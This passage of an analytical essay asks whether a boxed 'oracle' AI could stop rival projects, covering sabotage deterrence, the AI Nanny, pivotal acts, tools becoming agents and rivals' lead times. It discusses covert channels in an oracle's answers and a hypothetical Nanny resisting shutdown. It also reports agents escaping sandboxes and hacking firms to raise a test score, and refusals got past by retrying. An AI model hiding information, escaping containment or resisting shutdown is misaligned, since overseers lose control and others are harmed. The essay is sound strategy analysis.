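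A chip could also prove roughly where it is by exchanging signals with known landmarks. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so if a signal reaches the chip and returns within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the landmark. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem nearer. The method is usually accurate enough to identify the country.

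Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that an AI could inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether the rival was following the rules. An oracle would suit this job, since it would only need to answer "yes" or "no". But the rival would have to trust an inspector that someone else had built, and operators who don't trust their own oracle will find it hard to recommend it to a foreign government.

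The scheme gets harder to enforce as building a dangerous AI takes fewer chips. Suppose it takes 10,000 chips today and better methods halve that number every year. After ten years it would take about ten, and inspectors would have to detect projects small enough to fit in a cupboard.

False alarms are another problem. If one data centre in 10,000 breaks the rules, and a test flags 99% of offenders but also 1% of innocent sites, it will flag about 100 innocent sites for every guilty one. That is tolerable if flagged sites are then inspected, but it would be disastrous if they were attacked.

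**Disabling rivals' systems.** *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI's critique of a proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage, argues that such attacks would probably only buy time. Developers keep copies of their work and can go back to the last good one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay also describes war games in which players representing America and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but the author had not yet seen it stop AI development in any game.

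If each successful attack delays a rival by three months, the operators need four a year to keep that rival from making progress, for as long as the danger lasts. They also have to stop every rival. With 20 rival projects and a 95% chance of success against each, the chance of stopping all 20 is about 36%, assuming that the attacks succeed or fail independently. An oracle might devise a far more thorough plan, but the operators would again be carrying out a plan whose effects they can't fully check.

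The oracle might help persuade governments to act by supplying a demonstration, such as a controlled test in which an AI does something that leading experts had considered impossible. Governments could then pass laws that apply to every project in their country. Unlike the operators, they already have police, courts and inspectors to enforce such laws. They could also agree with one another to limit the pace of AI development.

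Yudkowsky had little hope for this. He thought an AI that spread well-informed arguments on social media would be "cool" but would not stop the next laboratory from building an unfriendly AI. Christiano admitted that laws strict enough to matter would be unusual by historical standards, but he thought they were more likely to pass than Yudkowsky thought humanity was to survive.

An oracle that is good at persuasion can also persuade people of things that aren't true. Ministers who have seen only its arguments can't tell whether the danger it describes is real, so independent scientists would have to reproduce the evidence without using the oracle. That would slow the work down, but it would make persuasion the easiest of the four means to check, and the only one that a private group could begin openly and lawfully alone.

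**Overwhelming technical advantage.** Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed a team that used AI to develop superweapons and take control. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state that used AI this way might be able to locate every hidden nuclear submarine, or shoot down any missile fired at it, so that no other country could retaliate. It could then tell everyone else to stop building AI.

An oracle can supply only designs. Its operators also need factories, test ranges and soldiers, and other countries will probably notice these preparations before they are complete. Christiano also pointed out that a group with this much power could dictate far more than limits on computers. States would correctly see it as a threat to their existence, however modest its stated aims. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world in secret, and how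 forcefully governments would respond.

### The AI Nanny

People have to carry out all four of these methods for years. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed giving the job to the AI. He thought that nobody could stop technology from advancing, that small groups would be able to do more and more damage with it, and that human regulators were too slow to keep up. He also thought that a limited guardian would be much easier to build than Yudkowsky's Friendly AI.

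The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, by roughly the margin that separates people from apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. Its goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its mission, avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would also have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. Before the handover, humanity could decide what kind of future it wanted.

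This solves the problem of human speed by giving up containment. The Nanny is what Bostrom calls a sovereign, an AI that acts on its own judgement. It would do so for two centuries, with no answers for its operators to read before it acts. If it has a 99% chance of behaving well in any given year, it has about a 13% chance of doing so for all 200 years. At 99.9% a year, the chance is about 82%.

One objection Goertzel answered was that a Nanny would need a world government. He replied "yes it would … sort of". Either some group would install it without asking anyone, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. He expected cooperation to become easier once leaders understood the risks.

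Goertzel was less convincing about shutdown. He argued that Omohundro's case for power-seeking machines applies mainly to AIs that compete with rivals of about equal strength, and that the Nanny would have none. But the block-stacking AI has no rivals either, and it covers its off button because it expects that somebody might press it. The Nanny's instructions make this problem worse, because a better off switch is a technology that threatens its mission. Goertzel wanted the Nanny to stay open to the suggestion that it had misunderstood its goals, but he conceded that it might misunderstand that instruction too. He called the problem tough and said the Nanny only had to be better than the alternatives.

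### Critch's objection: the plan makes enemies

The AI researcher Andrew Critch accepted that AI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects carry on after somebody builds a safe AI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he denied that the first group should therefore use its AI to shut down the others by force. His main concern was the harm that such an intention does years before anyone acts on it.

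A laboratory with this plan has to hire people who are willing to attack other companies, or at least to tolerate it. Critch expected other institutions to refuse to work with the laboratory. He also expected its staff to distrust one another as the team grew, and to feel pressure to use their technology before competitors could defend themselves. In a later essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he added that the laboratory's own chief executive would have reason to worry. Someone willing to break into a competitor's computers for the greater good might leave with a copy of the AI for the same reason.

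The plan is also likely to leak. If 100 people know about it and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, there is about a 63% chance that it gets out that year. Rival laboratories would then fear for their property and even their physical safety. They would hurry to finish first, when the operators need them to be slow.

Critch wanted developers to demonstrate their systems' capabilities to influential outsiders with no stake in the race, who could then help bring in regulation. He agreed that humanity should have a way to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, but he didn't think AI companies should be the ones to prepare it.

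One commenter replied that people who talk about pivotal acts generally assume that outsiders can't be persuaded, so telling these people to leave the job to the United Nations is no use. The commenter wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another commenter thought that every strategy needs a mix of technical and political ability, and that a group with less of one needs more of the other.

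In the later essay, Critch gave an example of a change that many institutions could make together, without any single laboratory imposing it on the rest. Each would build part of an "AI immune system", which would include a much more secure internet and a network of devices that could disable any computers running a rogue AI.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer on Earth, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be honest that such things are scary. Another reader wondered what would happen if an American system decided, perhaps wrongly, that there was a rogue AI in China or Russia.

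Yudkowsky was right that spreading the work among many institutions doesn't remove the coercion, but it does change who is coerced. A government that switches off an illegal data centre on its own territory is enforcing its own law, which most people already accept it may do, while a company that does this to a competitor is committing a crime. Critch's proposal deals with countries that refuse to join no better than Yudkowsky's does. But it would leave far fewer projects to stop by force, and the operators would not have to threaten everyone to reach them.

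### Would other states sabotage the project?

Governments can respond in more ways than laboratories can. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no major power would do nothing while another acquired a superintelligence. A rival that lost control of its AI would endanger everybody, and one that kept control could dominate everybody else, so other states have a reason to wreck the project before it is finished. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the major powers.

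Hendrycks and colleagues direct the argument at proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, but it applies equally to an oracle whose purpose is to stop every other project. A box would do little to reassure foreign governments, because good containment makes the operators more likely to keep control of the AI and so end up with a power nobody else has. The operators would also find it hard to protect the site. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a large data centre would take three to five times as long to build deep underground and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

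Critics doubt that states would really do this. Let $p$ be the chance, in a government's opinion, that the project will lead to its country's domination or destruction, and $L$ the loss if that happens. Let $s$ be the chance that sabotage prevents it, and $C$ the expected cost of retaliation. The government gains by attacking if

$$s\,p\,L > C$$

If $L$ is 100, $C$ is 20 and sabotage has a 50% chance of working, the government should attack once it thinks domination is more than 40% likely. If sabotage has only a 10% chance of working, the government should never attack, even if it is certain it will be dominated.

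Each quantity is in dispute. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable while AI improves gradually, so a government may never see a moment when $p$ is clearly high. People also regard training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. The 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which could make $C$ enormous. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that one another's progress will be harder for governments to observe than the proposal assumes.

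A co-author of a critique from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is credible only if a country is willing to use nuclear weapons. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that countries have rarely struck first, even when they had a clearer case. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it gambled, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

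Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. America has never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no one has used a cyberattack to take down its power grid. They would treat fully automated AI research as one obvious warning sign, and they expect it to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also say that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project for good, because it shows that a government is serious and forces the developer to move money from research to defence.

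MIRI thinks the proposal's main weakness is that it lacks a clear line governments can monitor. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because governments can see these more easily than progress in software. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that America become more resilient instead of joining an all-out race to be first.

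The critics make a good case that sabotage might not work, but this helps the operators only a little. A government might try it without being sure of success, and a delay of a few months could use up the operators' lead. If sabotage works reliably, governments could use it against reckless projects today without anybody's oracle. If it mostly causes delays, the operators may finish their system, but they will need something much better than sabotage to stop everyone else. Similarly, if the operators can hide their project from foreign intelligence agencies, other groups can probably hide theirs from the operators.

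## How one contained system leads to many uncontained ones

A rival can defeat the operators' plan without sabotaging them, just by building a comparable AI and leaving it uncontained before they finish. The operators' own success may help the rival do this.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai put this problem to Stuart Armstrong in a discussion on LessWrong in 2012. His argument has four premises:

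1. An oracle is a short step from an unfriendly AI and a long way from a Friendly one.
2. Knowledge of how to build oracles spreads.
3. Somebody with that knowledge fails to contain an oracle, or deliberately turns it into an AI that acts on its own initiative.
4. This happens before anyone has used an oracle to make the world safe.

Dai stated the first three and implied the fourth when he asked why it would matter that the first AIs were oracles if unfriendly ones "follow immediately after".

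The first premise is that turning an oracle into an agent takes less work than making that agent Friendly. An oracle that can plan how to stop a rival project already has the knowledge and reasoning an agent would need, so a programmer only has to connect its answers to something that carries them out. To make the agent Friendly, somebody also has to decide what it should value, and Dai found it hard to see how an oracle would help with ethics.

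The third premise becomes more likely to be true as knowledge spreads. Suppose each group with an oracle has a 90% chance of keeping it contained for a year, independently of the others. The chance that every group succeeds is then about 35% for ten groups and about 0.5% for fifty.

Dai made an exception for a project that could stay secret. He later granted that he might be underestimating how long the knowledge would take to spread, especially from a military project. But he added that armed forces didn't seem to have more success with network security than anyone else.

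Armstrong agreed that it would be hopeless to announce that oracles were extremely dangerous and then let everyone have one. He recommended building an oracle only to groups that would otherwise build a dangerous AI, and he saw no drawback to that. He also thought the first oracle would give people time they wouldn't have if the first powerful AI were a genie. They would realise that superintelligence was possible while they were still alive to do something about it, and might take safety seriously. Researchers could use the time for experiments, including work on Friendly AI, which otherwise depended on getting a theory right without testing it.

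Dai asked how long the window would last. Armstrong didn't give a figure, but he said oracles would help most in a medium-speed takeoff. A fast takeoff would leave no time for experiments, and in a slow one, people would have moved beyond oracles before AI became intelligent enough to be dangerous.

Vladimir Nesov, another participant, asked where they would have moved to. Today the obvious answer is agents. Companies first offered language models mainly as programs that answered questions, then let them browse the web, run code and work on their own. In a slow takeoff, the operators would be trying to confine a kind of AI that other people had been using freely for years.

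### Could safety guidelines make things worse?

Dai did see a drawback to steering dangerous projects towards oracles, since it might be better to persuade the developers not to build such an AI at all. Nesov added that safety guidelines for oracles could make it harder to argue against building powerful AI in general. Armstrong thought this was possible, but said that in his experience getting developers to admit there might be a safety problem was "over 90% of the battle". Nesov replied that it would do no good if they admitted only to a problem that the guidelines seemed to solve, and that this might be worse than no understanding at all.

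Who is right depends on what a developer would do without the guidelines. Suppose that without them, a company has a 30% chance of giving up and a 70% chance of building an uncontained AI, and that with them, it would certainly build an oracle. The guidelines then reduce the danger only if the oracle has less than a 70% chance of ending up uncontained. Armstrong's approach makes sense for a company that nobody could have stopped, provided that its oracle stays contained.

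### Why owners would remove the limits

In 2016 the essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gave two reasons to expect that it wouldn't. The first is that people are slow. Suppose an AI takes an hour to plan each step of a job and a person takes another hour to approve it. Removing the person makes the work twice as fast. If a better AI plans ten times faster, each step takes 66 minutes with the person and six minutes without, so removing the person now makes the work 11 times faster. In general, the gain is

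$$\frac{m/s + h}{m/s} = 1 + \frac{hs}{m}$$

where $m$ is the original planning time, $h$ is the approval time and $s$ is how many times faster the AI has become. Every improvement in the AI therefore gives its owner a stronger reason to stop checking its work.

Gwern also describes how people contributed less and less to "advanced chess", in which players may consult a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters won by choosing among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking in the wrong place. The comparison is imperfect, because a chess program's suggestions are at least meant to win the game. Reviewers check an oracle's plans because they don't know what the plans are meant to achieve. But an owner who sees only that the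 reviewers are slow and sometimes wrong will still be tempted to remove them.

The second reason is that agents learn better. Suppose a chemist knows that a compound breaks down somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants to find the temperature to within one degree. A program that chooses each test can halve the range every time, so it needs ten tests, while one that learns from tests at random temperatures needs roughly a thousand. Gwern makes the same point with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after it began to play against itself.

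This second argument is weaker as a case for removing containment. AlphaGo's practice games could all have taken place in a sealed room. Many of the "actions" that Gwern lists, such as deciding which part of a text to examine or how long to spend on a question, happen inside the computer, and an oracle can do these things too. Containment limits an AI more when the knowledge has to come from outside. Playing against itself won't teach an oracle how a foreign ministry reacts to a proposal, and the operators of a demon in a box need that kind of knowledge.

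The AI's own advice may also lead people to remove its limits. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong asks what plan a tool would recommend for a difficult goal. A good plan makes the best use of the owner's resources, and the most useful of these may be the AI itself. For almost any goal, the best plan could therefore be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". A complicated plan might also turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to follow its advice so regularly that it was effectively in charge.

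A reader objected that a tool told to do a limited task and then stop would not create an agent that runs forever. The reply was that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and that plan can be to build an agent. Another reader wondered how anyone would keep people from making a tool more agent-like when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This gradual change is probably the more realistic worry, because it doesn't require the tool to recommend anything.

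### What companies have done

Turning a language model into an agent takes little work. A short program gives the model a goal and a list of available commands, such as "search the web" or "run this code". The model prints a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model prints the next command. Further training makes the model much better at this, but the basic program does not need a new kind of AI.

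Gwern's first prediction has held up well. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that coding and agentic tasks took Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. Some owners will keep a person in charge, for example where the law requires it or a mistake would be very expensive. But a plan to stop unfriendly AI works only if every capable group keeps the limits on its AI, and many have already dropped them.

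The evidence for the second prediction is more mixed. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* cites a well-known graph of the length of coding tasks that AI can attempt with some hope of success. The trend seems to have steepened sharply with the first "reasoning model", which the essay describes as roughly the first model trained as an agent. The timing fits Gwern's argument, though other things may have changed at the same time. A reasoning model can also reason inside a box and print only an answer, so the graph is stronger evidence for the benefits of training models like agents than for the benefits of connecting them to the world.

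Careless containment can also lead to the same result. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models reached the open internet during four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by one outside partner. Anthropic identified the evaluations by scanning about 481 million transcripts. The models were not attempting to take over anything, but the incidents show that a laboratory can depend on another organization's containment and may need to search extensively to discover that it failed.

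### The timing condition

Whether other groups' uncontained AIs defeat the strategy depends on when they arrive. Let $H$ be the operators' head start, meaning how far behind them the nearest rival would finish if neither group did any safety work. The plan can succeed only if

$$t_{\text{build}} + t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{ask}} + t_{\text{act}} < H$$

Here $t_{\text{build}}$ is the extra time that containment adds to construction. The other terms are the time spent checking the system, questioning it, and acting on its answers. The lead time is $H - t_{\text{build}}$.

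Suppose the nearest rival is six months behind. If the operators need four months for checks and three for action, they finish a month too late, even if containment adds no delay and the oracle answers at once. Cutting the checks to two months leaves one month for any other delays. The operators may have little choice but to cut the checks, which they control, because the time needed for action depends on factories, courts and foreign governments.

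More rivals make the condition harder to meet, because the fastest one sets the deadline. If each of five rivals independently has a 20% chance of finishing within seven months, the chance that none does is only 33%. The operators could improve these odds by acting first against the rival closest to finishing, if they know which one it is.

### How long leads last today

Today's models give some idea of how quickly competitors catch up, though nobody can measure a lead in a technology that doesn't exist yet. In early 2026, four leading companies reached much the same level within nine weeks, according to an index that combines many tests and is compiled by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models on 5 February, which scored about 155 and 156. Google released one that scored about 157 two weeks later, and Meta reached 155 in early April.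 The differences between these scores are smaller than the uncertainty in each one.

Open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months. A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the first day that a publicly available closed model matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

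The gap has tended to be wider for hacking skills, which are closer to what the operators would fear. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for October. The measured gap also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

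Here is how the example above, with four months of checks and three of action, would fare against each of these gaps.

| Comparison | Lag of open-weight models | Result of a seven-month plan |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | About 3 months | About 4 months too late |
| General ability, average since January 2026, reported in May (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 3 months too late |
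| Hacking, summer 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | Up to 3 months too late |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | Up to 1 month too late |
| Private tests (*How far behind are open models*) | 8 to 10 months | 1 to 3 months to spare |

Even in the last row, the operators have little time to build the box and ask questions. The table also overstates how much time they have, because the nearest closed rival is likely to finish before any open-weight model does.

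A real lead could be longer than these figures suggest, because they compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If the operators keep their best system private for three months, they add three months to their lead, unless their rivals do the same. Rivals may also take longer to catch up on longer tasks. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the best open model got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, but on short tasks it was only four months behind. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but a plan to stop rival projects would be more like the long task than the short ones.

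Public estimates can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on important tests. General tests don't measure those hacking abilities, so the release doesn't refute Amodei, but the later hacking figures are near or below the bottom of his range.

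The followers keep up despite having far fewer computers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in the previous year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Zhipu, now called Z.ai, produced the open models that came within months of the leaders in hacking ability. So a large advantage in hardware may not keep the operators years ahead.

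One possible reason is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Rivals can't distil a contained system whose answers never leave a sealed room, so a secret oracle might keep its lead longer than a product with millions of users. But rivals can still hire the people who built it, or work out the method after learning that such a system is possible.

The answers may also lose their value. The plan in *An AI-in-a-box success model* depends on an oracle that finds ways to break into computers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. The attacks covered six releases and cost roughly $1,000 each. Finding a flaw that nobody has fixed is harder, but an ability the operators hoped to have alone is becoming cheap.

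Even so, Armstrong's window has partly opened. In April 2026, AISI found some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models. The results prompted international warnings, and people did take the danger more seriously, as Armstrong hoped. AISI treats the months before open models catch up as preparation time for defenders. But strengthening computer systems within a few months is much easier than stopping every dangerous AI project in the world.

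### If somebody steals the weights

A thief could end the operators' lead in a day by copying the AI. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The shielded room, the limits on answers and the regular resets are part of the operators' building and procedures, so the thief would have the AI without most of the restrictions that made it an oracle.

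Good behaviour trained into the weights may not last either. AISI says that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. When one open model refused some hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. A developer that publishes weights also can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The same would be true of every copy of stolen weights that a thief passed on.

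Security therefore has to last as long as the plan. If the chance that somebody steals the weights is 5% each month, it is about 30% over a seven-month plan. Good physical isolation should lower the monthly risk considerably, but the staff who check and question the system need access to it, and more checks mean more people with access.

### Does AI research help the leader?

AI that helps with AI research can make a lead longer or shorter. Suppose the operators have 12 months of work left and their rival has 18, so the lead is six months. If AI makes only the operators twice as fast, they finish in six months and their lead grows to a year. If it makes both groups twice as fast, they finish in six and nine months, and the lead shrinks to three.

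Once the oracle exists, further research by the operators no longer lengthens their lead, because the rival only has to reach the oracle's existing level, and the date depends on the rival's own speed. If the rival is six months away and doubles its speed, it gets there in three. The operators can use AI to speed up their checks and preparations, but they can't safely hand the checks to the system they are checking.

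The amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. Thomas Kwa has examined this question for Anthropic, and the discussion of his model includes a limiting case. If a researcher spends half their time coding and the other half on work that AI doesn't speed up, even instant coding can only double the pace. A slow human overseer limits the pace in the same way. A company that wants faster research will therefore look for ways to automate the non-coding half as well.

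Operators also need to know how fast they and their rivals are moving, but they may not be able to learn this from companies' own accounts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a survey about the use of models provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that the argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. An operator who overlooked this possibility when assessing a rival would overestimate how much time was left.

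Groups that don't contain their AI have a financial advantage. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Companies can spend that revenue on more computing power, which produces better models and then more revenue. Operators who contain their best system give up what it could have earned. A government could pay for their computers instead, but a private group would keep falling behind its competitors while its system stayed contained.

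### Byrnes's case for stopping at oracles

In 2019, Steve Byrnes drew the opposite conclusion from the temptation to build agents. *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* assumes that researchers could build a capable oracle that gave honest answers, and argues that an agreement to stop at oracles would be easier to keep than an agreement about which agents were safe.

Byrnes argued that however good a safe design is, somebody will always be able to get more power by leaving out the safety features, so at some point everyone has to agree not to build the more dangerous machine. He suggested stopping when oracles arrive, because they could already speed up science and help people think through their decisions. If the first oracle turned out to be too weak, people could ask it how to design a better one and make the changes themselves.

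Byrnes thought that oracles had two advantages as a stopping point. The first was a simple rule: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task that people can.) Outside auditors would have at least some chance of checking this, but would find it much harder to decide whether an agent's effect on the world was small enough. The second was a technical barrier. Turning an oracle into an agent should take more work than making a cautious agent dangerous, which a rogue employee could do by deleting the code that makes it ask for permission. Byrnes said that how high this barrier was, and whether it existed at all, would depend on how people built the oracle.

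A language model is easy to turn into an agent. The short program that does this is no harder to write than the change Byrnes feared the rogue employee would make. An oracle that had never trained on practical tasks might make a poor agent at first, but anyone with the weights could train it further.

The simple rule is more promising, though people could obey it and still defeat its purpose. An employee could read each command off the screen and type it into another computer without thinking. One of Byrnes's readers similarly argued that a person who is technically still involved may make little practical difference. Byrnes also wanted to allow robots and other automated systems with narrow abilities, but wasn't sure how narrow they had to be. A second reader expected a company that had been improving such a system for years to insist that it was still narrow after every upgrade, especially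 if refusing the upgrade would help competitors.

When a reader asked about a voice assistant that could phone a hospital on request, Byrnes answered that it would definitely be an agent. By that standard, the coding agents companies sell today would break the rule if they count as general AI. An agreement in 2019 could have stopped companies from starting to develop such agents, but an agreement now would have to make them give up products that earn billions of dollars.

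A ban that lasted for years could also make the first violation worse. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that language models used as tools don't directly threaten humanity, but will make agents more dangerous when they arrive. If oracles improved for five years under Byrnes's rule, the first group to break it could immediately connect a very capable planner to the world. The essay therefore suggests that it might be better to speed up research on agents and slow down work on planners. This would expose problems while agents were weak, but it would also help the groups that the operators are trying to stop.

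Byrnes has a good argument that stopping at oracles would be easier than policing degrees of safety in agents, but it doesn't show that either is easy. He told a reader that the comparison would be moot if both kinds of agreement were impossible. In 2022 he added a note saying that the essay had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking. Under his proposal, the agreement would keep dangerous agents out of the world, so the operators would no longer need an oracle that could stop every rival by itself.

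Governments can already restrict a model that a single company runs. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. A rule allowing only oracles would be far harder to enforce once a model's weights were public, because no company could recall the copies.

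## Smaller uses of a contained system, and prevention by agreement

Even if an oracle can't stop every rival, researchers might use it to work out how to build a Friendly AI, and its operators might use its findings to persuade governments and companies to slow AI development. The operators wouldn't have to shut anyone down for either use, but other people would have to believe the results and act on them.

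### Outputs that people can check

In 2010 Paul Christiano asked how people could use an AI that they knew to be unfriendly. He proposed accepting only outputs that they could check, such as proofs, whose validity doesn't depend on whether a hostile AI wrote them.

One optimist replied that smarter programs would come with smarter boxes, because extra intelligence helps containment as much as escape. But someone still has to design those boxes, and Christiano's rule was an attempt to do that.

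The rule leaves the AI some influence whenever more than one answer would pass the check. If $N$ answers would pass, the AI's choice among them can carry up to

$$\log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

of hidden information. A large number has only one set of prime factors, so an AI that has to list them in order of size has no choice to make. A program that sorts a list of names is different, because a vast number of programs would work. If either of two instructions would do at 100 places in the program, the AI can choose among $2^{100}$ versions and hide 100 bits, enough for a twelve-letter word. The operators could insist on the shortest program that works, but it is usually much harder to check that no shorter program exists than to check that this one sorts names.

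### Help with building a Friendly AI

Alignment research, the study of how to make an AI's goals reliably good for people, looks like a promising use for such a system. Researchers can divide much of it into smaller problems, some of which have answers people can check. They can also publish what they learn so other developers benefit. Stuart Armstrong hoped in 2012 that oracles would help this way, though Wei Dai doubted there would be enough time before uncontained AIs followed.

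AI laboratories already use AI for safety work, though they use ordinary models rather than sealed oracles. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable AI. The investor and blogger Michael Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that safety and security staff can use the new model during the wait. If Anthropic trained four such models a year, its safety staff would have 56 days a year in which they could use the newest model and the capability researchers could not.

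Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Parekh reports that its models found a large share of them. This work fits Christiano's rule because an engineer can often try the attack, fix the flaw and try the attack again. The number of fixes shows that the company's computers are harder to break into, but not that its models have good goals, since a model with bad goals could have found the same flaws.

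Other measurements cover AI research as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on the share of the company's research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. That share could rise without alignment research getting any faster.

What matters is which kind of research AI speeds up more. Let $A$ be the years of alignment research still needed at today's pace, and $C$ the years until somebody builds an AI that would be dangerous without it. If AI makes the first kind of work $a$ times faster and the second $c$ times faster, alignment is ready in time only if

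$$\frac{A}{a} < \frac{C}{c}$$

If alignment needs six more years of work and the danger is three years away, doubling the speed of both leaves three years of alignment work and only one and a half years to do it. To finish in time, AI would have to speed up alignment research more than twice as much as it speeds up everything else.

It may well do the opposite, because progress in alignment is harder to check. Developers can test automatically whether a program runs, and a computer can check every step of a proof. But a claim that some training method will keep a superhuman AI safe is about a machine nobody has built. The method might work on every model developers can test and fail on the first one capable enough to gain by resisting it. A proof could show that the method meets a written definition of safety, but people would still have to judge whether the definition was right.

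Suppose an oracle proposes 1,000 methods, of which 100 would work. Reviewers approve 90 of the good ones, but also 270 of the 900 bad ones, because these look just as convincing. Only a quarter of the approved methods work. If the reviewers approved only nine bad methods, the share would rise to 91%. A hostile oracle could make the share much lower by proposing only bad methods that it expected reviewers to approve.

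The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that anyone is a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent AI, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Amodei believes that safe AI is possible, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

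People could reasonably give an oracle many small parts of alignment research whose answers they can check. They would still have to judge for themselves whether the whole method is safe enough to use. Other developers would also have to adopt the method because, like Scientist AI's guardrail, it would protect people only from the AIs that use it.

### Demonstrations of danger

The other modest use of a contained AI is to demonstrate the danger, giving people a reason to stop developing dangerous AI. An accident in 2026 showed how effective such a demonstration can be. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

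According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the breach rattled even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading supporter of faster AI development. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said the world might have to slow AI development to give society time to prepare. People had warned for decades that an AI might break out of its test environment to pursue a narrow goal, but in this breach one did, and the victims could look for traces in their own systems.

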